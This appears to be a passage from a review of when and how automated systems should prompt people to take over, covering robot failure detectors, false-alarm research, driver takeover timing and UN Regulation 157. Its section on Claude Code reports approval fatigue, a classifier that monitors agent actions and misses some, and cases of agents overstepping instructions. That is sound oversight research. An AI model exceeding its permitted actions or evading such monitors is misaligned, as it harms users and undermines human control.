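However, no people took part in these experiments. A trained network with a success rate of 0.84 served as the expert, and during the warm-up it intervened whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than a set amount. AIM's loss function uses the same test. The trigger therefore had to imitate a formula that its designers already knew, applied without lapses in attention or time spent understanding the scene. Attempts to predict when people interrupt web agents suggest that real operators might be much harder to imitate.

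### Prompting only when help is likely to work

A takeover may not help a robot that is in trouble. The operator might not know the way out either, or the robot might free itself in a few seconds. Jiang and colleagues trained a trigger that accounts for both possibilities.

Its inputs cover the recent past, so that it can distinguish a brief pause from a gradual loss of progress. They include the robot's speed and changes of position, the area explored, the time since the last prompt and a series of local maps showing where obstacles make movement difficult. The network condenses these inputs into a shared summary, from which it makes two predictions on a scale from 0 to 1:

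- The autonomy score estimates how much progress the robot will make alone. Its training data leave out periods when the robot was following an operator's waypoint.
- The helpfulness score estimates how much progress will follow an intervention. It learns from how far the explored area grew after past interventions.

These scores don't decide the matter directly. They make the network's summary more informative, and a separate part of the network uses that summary to estimate the long-term reward from prompting or staying silent. It learns from the following rewards:

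- At each step the robot gains 1 point if the explored area has grown and loses 1 if it has not.
- A prompt that leads to an intervention and then to progress earns 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)) points, where Δ is the increase in explored area.
- A prompt that leads to an intervention but no progress costs 1 point.
- A prompt that nobody answers costs 1 point if the robot makes progress anyway and earns 1 if it stays stuck.

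The second rule gives more than 6 points for any progress after an intervention, but only 1 for progress without a prompt. This could reward unnecessary prompts, because the robot might have made the same progress alone. In the 40 states that Jiang's team replayed, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help than without it. Interventions there helped on average, but this doesn't show that every prompt was worthwhile.

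The researchers trained the network on 134 simulated missions, then tested it on new maps. Simulated operators, modelled on 27 people from the tunnel study, answered every prompt immediately. The researchers compared the network with the fixed rules and with a score rule, which prompts the operator when the autonomy score is below 0.2 and the helpfulness score is above 0.2.

| Simulated operator | Trigger | Area explored (m²) | Recovery time (s) | Area per prompt (m²) |
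|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Fixed rules | 199.0 | 70.5 | 8.3 |
| Expert | Score rule | 218.6 | 43.8 | 14.6 |
| Expert | Trained trigger | 232.0 | 29.1 | 21.1 |
| Novice | Fixed rules | 189.7 | 100.6 | 4.7 |
| Novice | Score rule | 205.4 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
| Novice | Trained trigger | 217.0 | 41.2 | 16.7 |

These averages imply that the trained trigger issued about 11 prompts per mission with experts, compared with about 24 under the fixed rules. With novices, the figures are about 13 and 40. The score rule accounts for nearly 60% of the gain in explored area, so most of that gain came from assessing whether the robot could recover and whether help would work, and the more elaborate training added the rest. Jiang and colleagues then tried the trained trigger with 20 people supervising the real Spot robot.

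A trigger that depends partly on whether help is likely to work may not alert the operator when a robot is stuck and nobody is likely to free it. That makes sense in a search mission where the operator has other work. Not alerting anyone would be a poor choice if the robot had stalled on a level crossing, because its owner needs to know even if sending it a waypoint won't help.

### Failure detectors for general-purpose robot policies

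Vision-language-action models control a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction. One model can attempt many tasks, including some it has never practised. According to *SAFE*, these models succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% at new ones. A designer can't train a separate detector for every instruction a user might give, so the detector also has to work on unfamiliar tasks.

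*SAFE* predicts failure from the policy's features, the long lists of numbers it computes from each image just before choosing an action. The researchers found that features from failing attempts cluster together, even across different tasks. They trained a small network to turn the features into a failure score, using past attempts labelled only as successes or failures. The calculation adds less than a millisecond per decision.

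The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit that changes during the attempt. The limit comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of known successes to find a band that most successes should stay within. If the designer chooses a false-alarm rate of 5%, at most 5% of successful attempts should set off an alarm at any point. This holds only if new attempts resemble the ones used to set the limit.

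The study compared detectors by ROC-AUC, the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. A detector that guesses at random would score about 50.

| Basis of the failure score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's confidence in its chosen output | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Variation in the gripper command among ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
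| Similarity of features to past failures and successes | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| *SAFE*'s small network | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The first row shows the best of four measures of the policy's confidence. Its score averages only two of the four test settings, because the other policies don't produce the necessary probabilities. On OpenVLA, one of the two policies it covers, the confidence measure scored 50.3 on familiar tasks and 53.8 on new ones, while *SAFE* scored 72.7 and 73.5. OpenVLA's confidence in its output was thus almost useless for detecting its failures, as the missed grasp would suggest. The features carry information about failure, but with a score of 78, many attempts are still ranked in the wrong order.

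Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe several newer detectors. FIPER (2025) looks for unfamiliar features together with uncertainty about the planned actions. Foresight (2026) uses a model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions. VLA-FAIL (2026) introduces a measure that scores early detection as well as accuracy, and CheckVLA (2026) tests whether any of a fixed set of repairs could still save the attempt.

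### Whether acting on an alarm helps

An accurate alarm is of little use if it comes too late for any response to help. *RESCUE* tests this by saving the complete state of a simulated robot every few steps. The researchers later return to each saved state and try two responses, repeating each one several times with small random disturbances. One response is to let the policy continue. The other is a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, usually lowers and opens its gripper, and backs away before the policy tries again.

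The researchers replayed saved states 128,340 times with two recent vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 attempts on a set of deliberately varied tasks. Only 14 of those attempts had a saved state from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. With the scripted recovery also available, the number rose to 34, but in some other conditions recovery made matters worse. Whether an attempt can still succeed therefore depends on the available response as well as on the robot's state.

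When the policy simply continued, every detector also gave most of its alarms too late, after the last moment when success was still as likely as failure. However, that moment often came early in the attempt, and alarms at random times were also too late in about 73% of cases.

*RESCUE* then calculates how many false alarms a system can afford if it responds to every alarm by stopping the robot and starting again. The break-even rate is

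f* = p/(1 − p) × d · c · (T_f − t_d) / K,

where p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of failures detected. T_f is the length of a failed attempt, t_d is the average time of the alarm and c is the cost of one step. K is the full cost of a needless restart, including the new attempt. The researchers measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt takes a tenth as much effort as a reset.

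For OpenVLA-OFT and the rule about a motionless hand, p is 0.137 and d is 0.879. Each detected failure saves 87 steps at about 0.00103 resets per step, and K is about 1.24. The break-even rate is therefore 1.0% of successful attempts, but the rule's actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would break even at a rate of only about 3%. The main tests did not show that any real detector was better than never intervening.

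Researchers set the limit for a detector like *SAFE*'s to give false alarms on 5% of successful attempts, but the rate averaged 26.5% on tasks held back for testing. A limit chosen on familiar tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how often the system will interrupt people on new ones. The detector did better with weakened policies that failed more often, reducing costs in three of six tests.

These results depend heavily on how bad missed failures and false alarms are assumed to be. Every failure in *RESCUE* was a simulated robot running out of time, so leaving it alone wasted effort but broke nothing. If a failure could smash a glass jar or injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable. *RESCUE* also didn't test human takeover. A person might retrieve a block that the scripted movement can't reach, and after a false alarm they could glance at the robot and let it continue,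 which would waste much less effort than a reset.

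## How false alarms and missed alarms change the operator's behaviour

In the earlier example, where 20 moments in 1,000 needed a takeover, about one prompt in four was correct. That share is much smaller when takeovers are needed less often. Suppose a machine needs a takeover at only 1 moment in 1,000, and its trigger detects 95% of these moments but also prompts at 5% of the others. In 100,000 moments, the trigger detects 95 of the 100 that need a takeover and issues 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of its prompts are correct.

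In general,

share of prompts warranted = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f),

where b is the share of moments that need a takeover, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When b is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate. A trigger that caught all 100 needs would still be right only 2% of the time. If f fell to 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms to set against the 95 hits, and 49% of prompts would be warranted.

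The first trigger's silence is much more reliable than its prompts. It stays silent at about 94,900 moments, and only 5 of these, or 1 in 19,000, need a takeover. An operator who works with it long enough will learn that its prompts are nearly always wrong and that no takeover is needed when it is silent.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A prompt that is probably false can still be worth issuing if interruptions are cheap and late takeovers are expensive. The threshold has the same form as the one for an operator who is deciding whether to step in. If p is the chance that a takeover is needed, F the cost of a needless interruption and M the net loss that a needed takeover avoids, the system should issue a prompt when

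p > F / (F + M).

If a needless interruption wastes one minute and a needed takeover saves 30, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3%. The trigger with the 5% false-alarm rate then wastes more time than it saves, because its false alarms waste 4,995 minutes and its hits save 2,850. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would waste only 100 minutes. If each needed takeover saved 300 minutes, even the first trigger would save far more time than it wasted.

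Reasoning of this kind entered interface design largely through Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. The designer or user gives a value u to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts (A) and whether the user has the goal (G). Acting and not acting are equally good when the chance of the goal is

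p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}.

F is the difference in the first square brackets, and M is the difference in the last. Horvitz pointed out that these values change with the situation. A user who is absorbed in other work loses more from an interruption, so the threshold should rise. In the example above, if the user lost five minutes to an interruption instead of one, the threshold would rise from 3% to 14%.

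LookOut could also ask the user before acting. Asking does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want help, but is slightly worse when the user does. The program therefore had two thresholds, which users could set themselves. It did nothing when the chance that the user wanted help was low, asked when it was moderate and acted when it was high.

The rule assumes the system can estimate p well, but many detectors produce a score that is not a probability. It also treats each prompt as a separate event, but a false alarm may make the operator slower to answer the next prompt. In that case, the false alarm does more harm than wasting a minute.

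### Compliance and reliance

Meyer proposed in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001) that people trust a warning system in two ways. They show compliance when they act on an alert, and reliance when they don't act as long as there is no alert. Meyer developed the distinction further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). A perfectly rational operator's compliance would depend only on how often alerts are correct, and their reliance only on how often the absence of an alert is correct. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

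People adjust imperfectly to how valid warnings are. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students used a warning light to help them look for a visual signal in a simulated production task. They took some account of the warnings' validity but kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the distinction with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while checking a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no aid. The others heard a spoken alert, and the researchers told them about its errors in advance.

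| Aid | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

People with the false-alarm-prone aid distinguished failures from normal readings less well, and more slowly, than people with no aid. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to correct alerts, probably because they checked the gauge first, while the group with the perfect aid took 0.41 seconds. They still went along with 35% of the false alarms.

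The false alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so people could safely ignore the gauge while it was silent. But their tracking suffered even then, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two. Misses did not affect compliance. When the miss-prone aid issued an alert, people responded in 0.37 seconds.

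Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses to people's general opinion of a system, because people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss. This is plausible, but the experiment was an extreme case and had only eight people in each group. The false-alarm-prone aid issued an alert in 72 of 80 trials, and each alert raised the chance of a failure only from 50% to 56%. In another experiment, with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable, false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, though each kind of error reduced both.

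### The cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory

Repeated false alarms can lead people to answer alerts slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Laboratory studies have found it many times, but it did not appear in the air traffic control records that Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. The records covered 495 alerts about aircraft that might come too close to each other, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them late.

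The same team's *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) covers 497 alerts at five facilities and also reports that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were more common. The two papers are so similar that the second adds little independent support.

Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They were already watching the traffic, so they could judge an alert against what they knew. An operator who is busy with something else cannot do that. More than half of the controllers' alerts were also true, compared with 2% in the example at the start.

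*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a much worse system. Experts judged 313 of its conflict alerts, or 99.9%, to be false, partly because data from different position sensors did not match. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said the false alerts increased their workload, and 10 said the alerts reduced their awareness of the situation. The survey can't establish whether the controllers also responded more slowly to true alerts.

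### Catching what the trigger misses

An experiment that tests whether prompts make operators complacent has to compare how many failures people catch when they have no alarm with how many they catch when their alarm misses the failure.

In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) gave 65 students a flight simulation in which they had to keep a cursor centred, manage fuel and watch four engine gauges. Each of three ten-minute blocks had 16 engine faults, which lasted up to ten seconds each. One group had no alarm. The other four had a red alert that never gave a false alarm but missed between 1 and 5 of the 16 faults.

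People without an alarm detected 73% of the faults. The researchers report only the combined result for the groups with alarms, but the share of missed faults that people caught themselves follows from it, if they dealt with every fault the alarm announced:

| Faults the alarm caught | Faults caught by alarm and person together | Implied share of the alarm's misses that people caught |
|---|---|---|
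| 68.75% | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 33% |

On this reading, people with a poor alarm kept watching about as well as people with none, while those with the best alarm caught only a third of what it missed. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this. People with the two most reliable alarms looked at the gauges least. Those with the least reliable alarm looked at them more and more, until they behaved much like the group without an alarm.

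The figures in the last column are fragile, however, because the best alarm missed only 39 faults across its whole group. If people had failed to deal with about 3% of the faults it announced, they would have caught the faults it missed at the normal unaided rate. The differences in combined detection among the four alarm groups were also not statistically significant.

The alarms helped despite some loss of vigilance. With the best alarm, person and alarm together missed 4% of the faults, whereas people alone missed 27%. The least reliable alarm also improved detection, but it didn't reduce the effort people spent watching the gauges, and their tracking got worse over time while the other groups' tracking improved. Onnasch and colleagues relate this to an earlier review of 22 studies, which found that people did worse with aids less than about 70% reliable than with no aid.

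Other experiments test complacency less directly. Bailey and Scerbo (summarised by Onnasch and colleagues) compared aids that were 87%, 98% and 99.7% reliable in sessions of about 100 minutes. People with the more reliable aids noticed fewer of the faults the aid missed and took longer to do so, and experience with the system did not help. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) concluded that long experience might even make people worse at noticing these faults. But the aids also fixed the faults they found, so people had less reason to look at the display than they would with a system that only prompts them. The 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues has the same limitation.

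Also in 1993, May and colleagues found that people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job without it. The students in Dixon's miss-prone group seem to contradict this, since they caught about 95% of the failures their aid missed. However, they knew the aid would miss failures, and it missed four out of five, so they had much more reason to keep checking than an operator whose trigger fails once a month.

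### Alarms that show how likely trouble is

Showing how confident the system is can limit the harm from false alarms. A graded alarm might use red for probable trouble and amber for possible trouble, where a simple alarm would use red for both.

In one laboratory experiment, 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product, one every eight seconds. Half the participants had a simple alarm, and the other half had a graded one that issued the same number of alerts. For every 100 containers, the graded alarm produced 16 red alerts, of which 14 were correct, and 52 amber ones. Some people in each group could open a picture of the container to check it before deciding whether to make a repair.

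When people could not check the alarms, they acted on about 70% of the simple ones. With the graded system, they acted on 99% of red alerts and 31% of amber ones, and they made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, they made few wrong decisions with either system. But they checked 92% of the simple alarms and only 37% of the graded system's red ones, so the graded system left them more time to place orders. They completed more orders with it whether or not they could check.

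These results may depend on where the designer sets the thresholds. In a study of aircraft conflict alerts, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found signs that extra false alarms slowed responses to graded alerts more than to simple ones. Adding more grades may not help either. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, who tested a four-stage system, suggested that people might simplify it by treating the lower two stages alike and the upper two alike.

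Trouble was also common in the chemical plant, and grading alerts helps less when trouble is rare. Suppose the trigger from the start of this section could put 80 of its 95 hits and only 100 of its 4,995 false alarms into a red category, and the rest into amber. Red alerts would then be correct 44% of the time, up from 1.9% without grading. But only 15 of the 4,910 amber alerts, or 0.3%, would be correct, far below the 3% threshold. The amber alerts should therefore not interrupt anyone, though they could appear as a quiet mark on a display.

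### Approving by habit

Coding agents have produced a new version of the cry-wolf problem. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before running most commands or changing files. These were requests for approval, not for a takeover, but they also relied on the user paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an acceptance rate of 97%.

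A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they don't approve everything. But a plan is easier to have an opinion about than a shell command, and people may reject one because they prefer another approach. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

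Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with real projects. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Still, such a low refusal rate for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous is strong evidence that frequent requests are a poor safeguard.

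Anthropic responded by having software review the agent's actions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this as a preview in March, and it became the default on most individual and team plans in August. Actions that cannot do much harm go ahead, and a classifier examines the rest. A classifier is a model trained or instructed to sort cases into categories. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking for approval.

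The classifier works in two stages because dangerous actions are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. In tests on Anthropic's own traffic, the quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions and cut this to 0.4%. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's flags would be correct, compared with 17% after both stages. But the second stage also increased the number of missed alarms. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier could be less safe for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

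In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged for review by its safety systems. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they did.

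The experiment suggests that having a person check the commands a classifier allows would add very little protection. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused only 6, or 5%, which is lower than their overall refusal rate. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. But these testers were answering a steady stream of requests, and the experiment did not include anyone who saw a request only after the classifier had blocked several commands. Such a person might read the request more carefully, or might have stopped watching altogether.

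## When the prompt comes and what it shows

A correct prompt can still fail if it comes too late for the operator to respond, or if it leaves them unsure what is wrong. Researchers have measured timing most closely in cars that drive themselves while a person stands by. A typical takeover runs as follows:

1. The system detects a limit ahead, such as a stretch of road without lane markings.
2. It prompts the driver, and the time budget begins.
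3. The driver looks up and puts their hands on the wheel.
4. The driver makes a first deliberate input, which ends the takeover time. Researchers generally count this as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.
5. The driver steadies the car and deals with the hazard.
6. The car reaches the limit, and the time budget ends.

If the budget is too short, the car reaches the limit before the driver has steadied it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, therefore divide the budget into two parts:

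time budget = takeover time + buffer.

A driver who gets 7 seconds and makes a first input after 3 has a buffer of 4 seconds for everything else.

### How long drivers take

No single takeover time suits every situation. The review summarises an analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues (2019), which found averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in different studies and an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, the mean was only 1.14 seconds. Many of those drivers were probably already watching the road, whereas people in simulator experiments are often doing another task.

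Liang and colleagues list 23 factors that affect takeover time, many of them connected. Heavy traffic lengthens takeover time. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Other activities, especially mentally demanding ones, also tend to lengthen it, while urgency usually shortens it. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one experiment, but Körber's team found no significant difference.

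Drivers also take longer when they have longer. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested four budgets at 60 kilometres an hour:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

A fast takeover may therefore reflect a short time budget rather than an alert driver. Still, when the budget rose from 3 to 7 seconds, drivers took less than a second longer to take over, so most of the extra time remained as a buffer.

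With very little time to take over, drivers tend to overreact, and in the worst case they crash. More time brings steadier driving and fewer accidents, but after a certain point extra seconds add little safety, and drivers may find the process inefficient or take the prompt for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues draw this relationship as an upside-down U, but they offer it as a hypothesis for experiments to quantify.

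The upper end of that curve is poorly known. Researchers in the 11 studies the review compares suggested budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, but in eight of those studies they suggested the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Wan and Wu (2018) did test budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan (2020) asked older people about their experience and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

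### Why the average is a poor guide

Two groups in Körber's experiment show why a designer needs to know the spread of takeover times. Both were talking on the phone in medium traffic. The younger drivers averaged 3.70 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.97. The older drivers were quicker on average, at 3.25 seconds, but their standard deviation was 1.41.

Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so the calculation below assumes a lognormal curve, which has that shape. It also assumes that drivers need a 4-second buffer, the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit in another experiment. The table shows the share of each group that would have less than 4 seconds.

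| Time budget | Younger drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 75% | 49% |
| 8 s | 33% | 24% |
| 10 s | 2% | 5% |
| 12 s | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Adding a 4-second buffer to each group's average would give budgets of 7.7 seconds for the younger drivers and 7.3 for the older ones, but more than 40% of each group would have less than the full buffer. To give 99% of drivers the full buffer, the younger group needs 10.5 seconds and the older group 11.8. The older group needs the longer budget despite its faster average because its slowest members are slower than those in the younger group.

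The exact percentages depend on the assumed curve, and real drivers would probably respond a little later if they had 12 seconds instead of the 7 in the experiment. Liang and colleagues favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the road, but these require the car to predict the takeover time before it issues the prompt. If the driver takes longer than predicted, the buffer shrinks.

### A quick response can be a reflex

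Suppose two drivers receive a prompt because a lorry has stopped ahead. One brakes hard after 1.5 seconds without checking the mirror, and the car behind has to swerve. The other checks the mirror, sees a gap and changes lanes after 3 seconds. The first driver has the shorter takeover time, even though the second understood the scene better.

How quickly drivers put their hands back on the wheel is an even weaker measure of how well they understand what is happening. The time hardly changes from one situation to another, which suggests that the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding takes longer, and Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given 7 seconds to take over still had a poor grasp of the situation.

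Measures of the driving itself can mislead too. A driver can keep the minimum time to collision long by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may reflect surprise. Some researchers still treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, because it means the car never came close to hitting anything.

A car could test the driver's understanding directly by asking which lane is open. But as in Feng's roadworks example, the driver may look only because the car asked, and answering also takes attention and time they may need for the manoeuvre.

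### Early, late and staged prompts

An early prompt gives the driver more time, but the system has to predict further ahead and will be wrong more often. This trade-off applies to roadworks, bad weather and other events that the car detects only on the way. An early prompt needn't add false alarms for events known in advance, such as the motorway exit on a planned route.

A staged prompt first asks the driver to watch the road and then, if necessary, to take over. Suppose a car detects possible roadworks 20 seconds ahead, and one in four such detections requires a takeover. If the car immediately asked the driver to take over, the request would be unnecessary three times in four. If it waited until it was certain, 7 seconds before the roadworks, at least half of the drivers in the earlier example would have too short a buffer. With a staged prompt, the driver could watch the road for up to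 13 seconds before the car asked them to take over.

The driver would still look up for nothing three times in four. That is less disruptive than a needless takeover, but a driver who keeps seeing an ordinary road may stop looking. The first message may also make some drivers take control before they need to. Staging therefore seems most useful when the system often gets an early but doubtful sign of trouble and interrupting the driver does little harm.

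Conversational software can ask a follow-up question and choose its next message based on the answer, which makes longer sequences of messages possible. Feng warns that the benefits and timing measured for a fixed advisory may not apply to such an exchange. In one test-track study that Feng cites, conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they looked, but the reported analysis did not establish whether it improved their takeovers.

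### Sights, sounds, vibrations and reasons

Prompts that use two senses seem to work faster than those that use one. Liang and colleagues give average takeover times from an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), who tested every combination of visual, auditory and vibrating cues:

| Cue | Driver on the phone | Driver watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
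| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

On average, drivers responded about 0.3 seconds faster to paired cues than to single ones, a difference of roughly 9 metres at 110 kilometres an hour. A third cue brought no further gain. The differences between cues were small compared with those between drivers, with standard deviations ranging from 0.8 to 1.35 seconds. A second cue is perhaps most valuable as a backup, because a driver who isn't looking at the display can still hear or feel the prompt.

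None of these cues identifies the problem. A prompt could add "left lane closed", which would direct the driver's attention to the relevant part of the road. However, the driver needs time to take in the message, and the evidence that reasons help is weaker than it might appear. Feng notes that drivers can rate the information in a prompt more highly without becoming measurably more aware of the situation. A plausible explanation can also change people's confidence without making them more competent.

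A prompt's exact wording also matters because "Please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" give the driver different responsibilities. Software that writes its own messages might change the implied permission just by rephrasing them. For an urgent prompt, a short, prewritten reason is probably safer than a generated one.

### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for prompts in cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 kilometres an hour. It calls the prompt a transition demand, which must include a visual signal, a sound or vibration, and an instruction to take over, shown with a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop at once.

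The demand then follows a timetable:

- Within 4 seconds, it must become more insistent and include a vibration or similar physical warning, unless the car is stationary.
- Until the driver responds, the car must keep driving. It may slow down but must not stop without good reason.
- After at least 10 seconds without a response, it must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a standstill. A severe failure can justify starting this immediately.

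For a planned event, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event. A car that holds 130 kilometres an hour covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds, then needs another 160 to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the manoeuvre should normally use. The demand therefore has to come at least 520 metres before the event.

For an unplanned event, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, which may be much later. At that speed the sensors need a forward range of only 150 metres, or about 4 seconds of driving. The regulation derives this range from the car's own braking rather than relying on the driver to avoid an obstacle at that distance, and the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent.

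At an earlier stage, the car must keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If fewer than two of these signs have confirmed the driver's availability in the last 30 seconds, the car issues a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a transition demand. It also issues a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt.

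When a driver responds to the prompt by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that they are attentive. Looking at the road or the mirrors is enough. This rule prevents a handover to a driver who is still looking at a phone, but a driver can satisfy it without understanding what they see.

The driver can also take over without a demand. The system switches off if the driver, while holding the wheel, steers firmly enough or overrides it with the brake or accelerator. Pressing either pedal beyond a set threshold starts a transition demand. According to the introduction, the driver can override "at any time", but the detailed rules allow exceptions. The system may weaken or block an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre.

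The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour and added rules for changing lanes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, describes four later supplements and mentions no change to the timing of demands or to driver override. It also lists a British proposal from May 2026 that would replace "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction.

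In June, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the parties on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new rules.

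### Joining a conversation halfway through

A driver who takes over can see most of what matters through the windscreen, whereas an operator who joins a conversation needs to know what people have already said. In *Data Collection for Empirically Determining the Necessary Information for Smooth Handover*, Yamashita and Higashinaka (2022) had people take over from each other to investigate what information such an operator needs.

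Four operators worked in two pairs. Each pair spoke to ten users, and each user had three ten-minute video conversations: a chat about their favourite things, a consultation about a trip to Slovenia and a sales talk about vacuum cleaners. The two operators swapped users about every two minutes, which gave 240 switches in 60 conversations. The operators appeared as an avatar and disguised their voices, and nobody told the users about the switches. At each switch the operators exchanged handwritten notes in any format they liked.

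Over time, the notes became more structured. The operators put their own words on one side and the user's on the other, and drew arrows from each remark to its response. Linguists call such exchanges adjacency pairs. Yamashita and Higashinaka found 158 of them, of which 108 went beyond a simple pair such as question and answer, for example by including the operator's own comments. Those comments help the next operator stay consistent with the previous one. In one chat about chocolate, the first operator called it delicious, but the second claimed not to like sweets.

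For the consultation and sales tasks, the operators also wrote short labelled facts, such as "Length of stay: four days and three nights", which let a new operator see at a glance what the user had already said and what was still missing.

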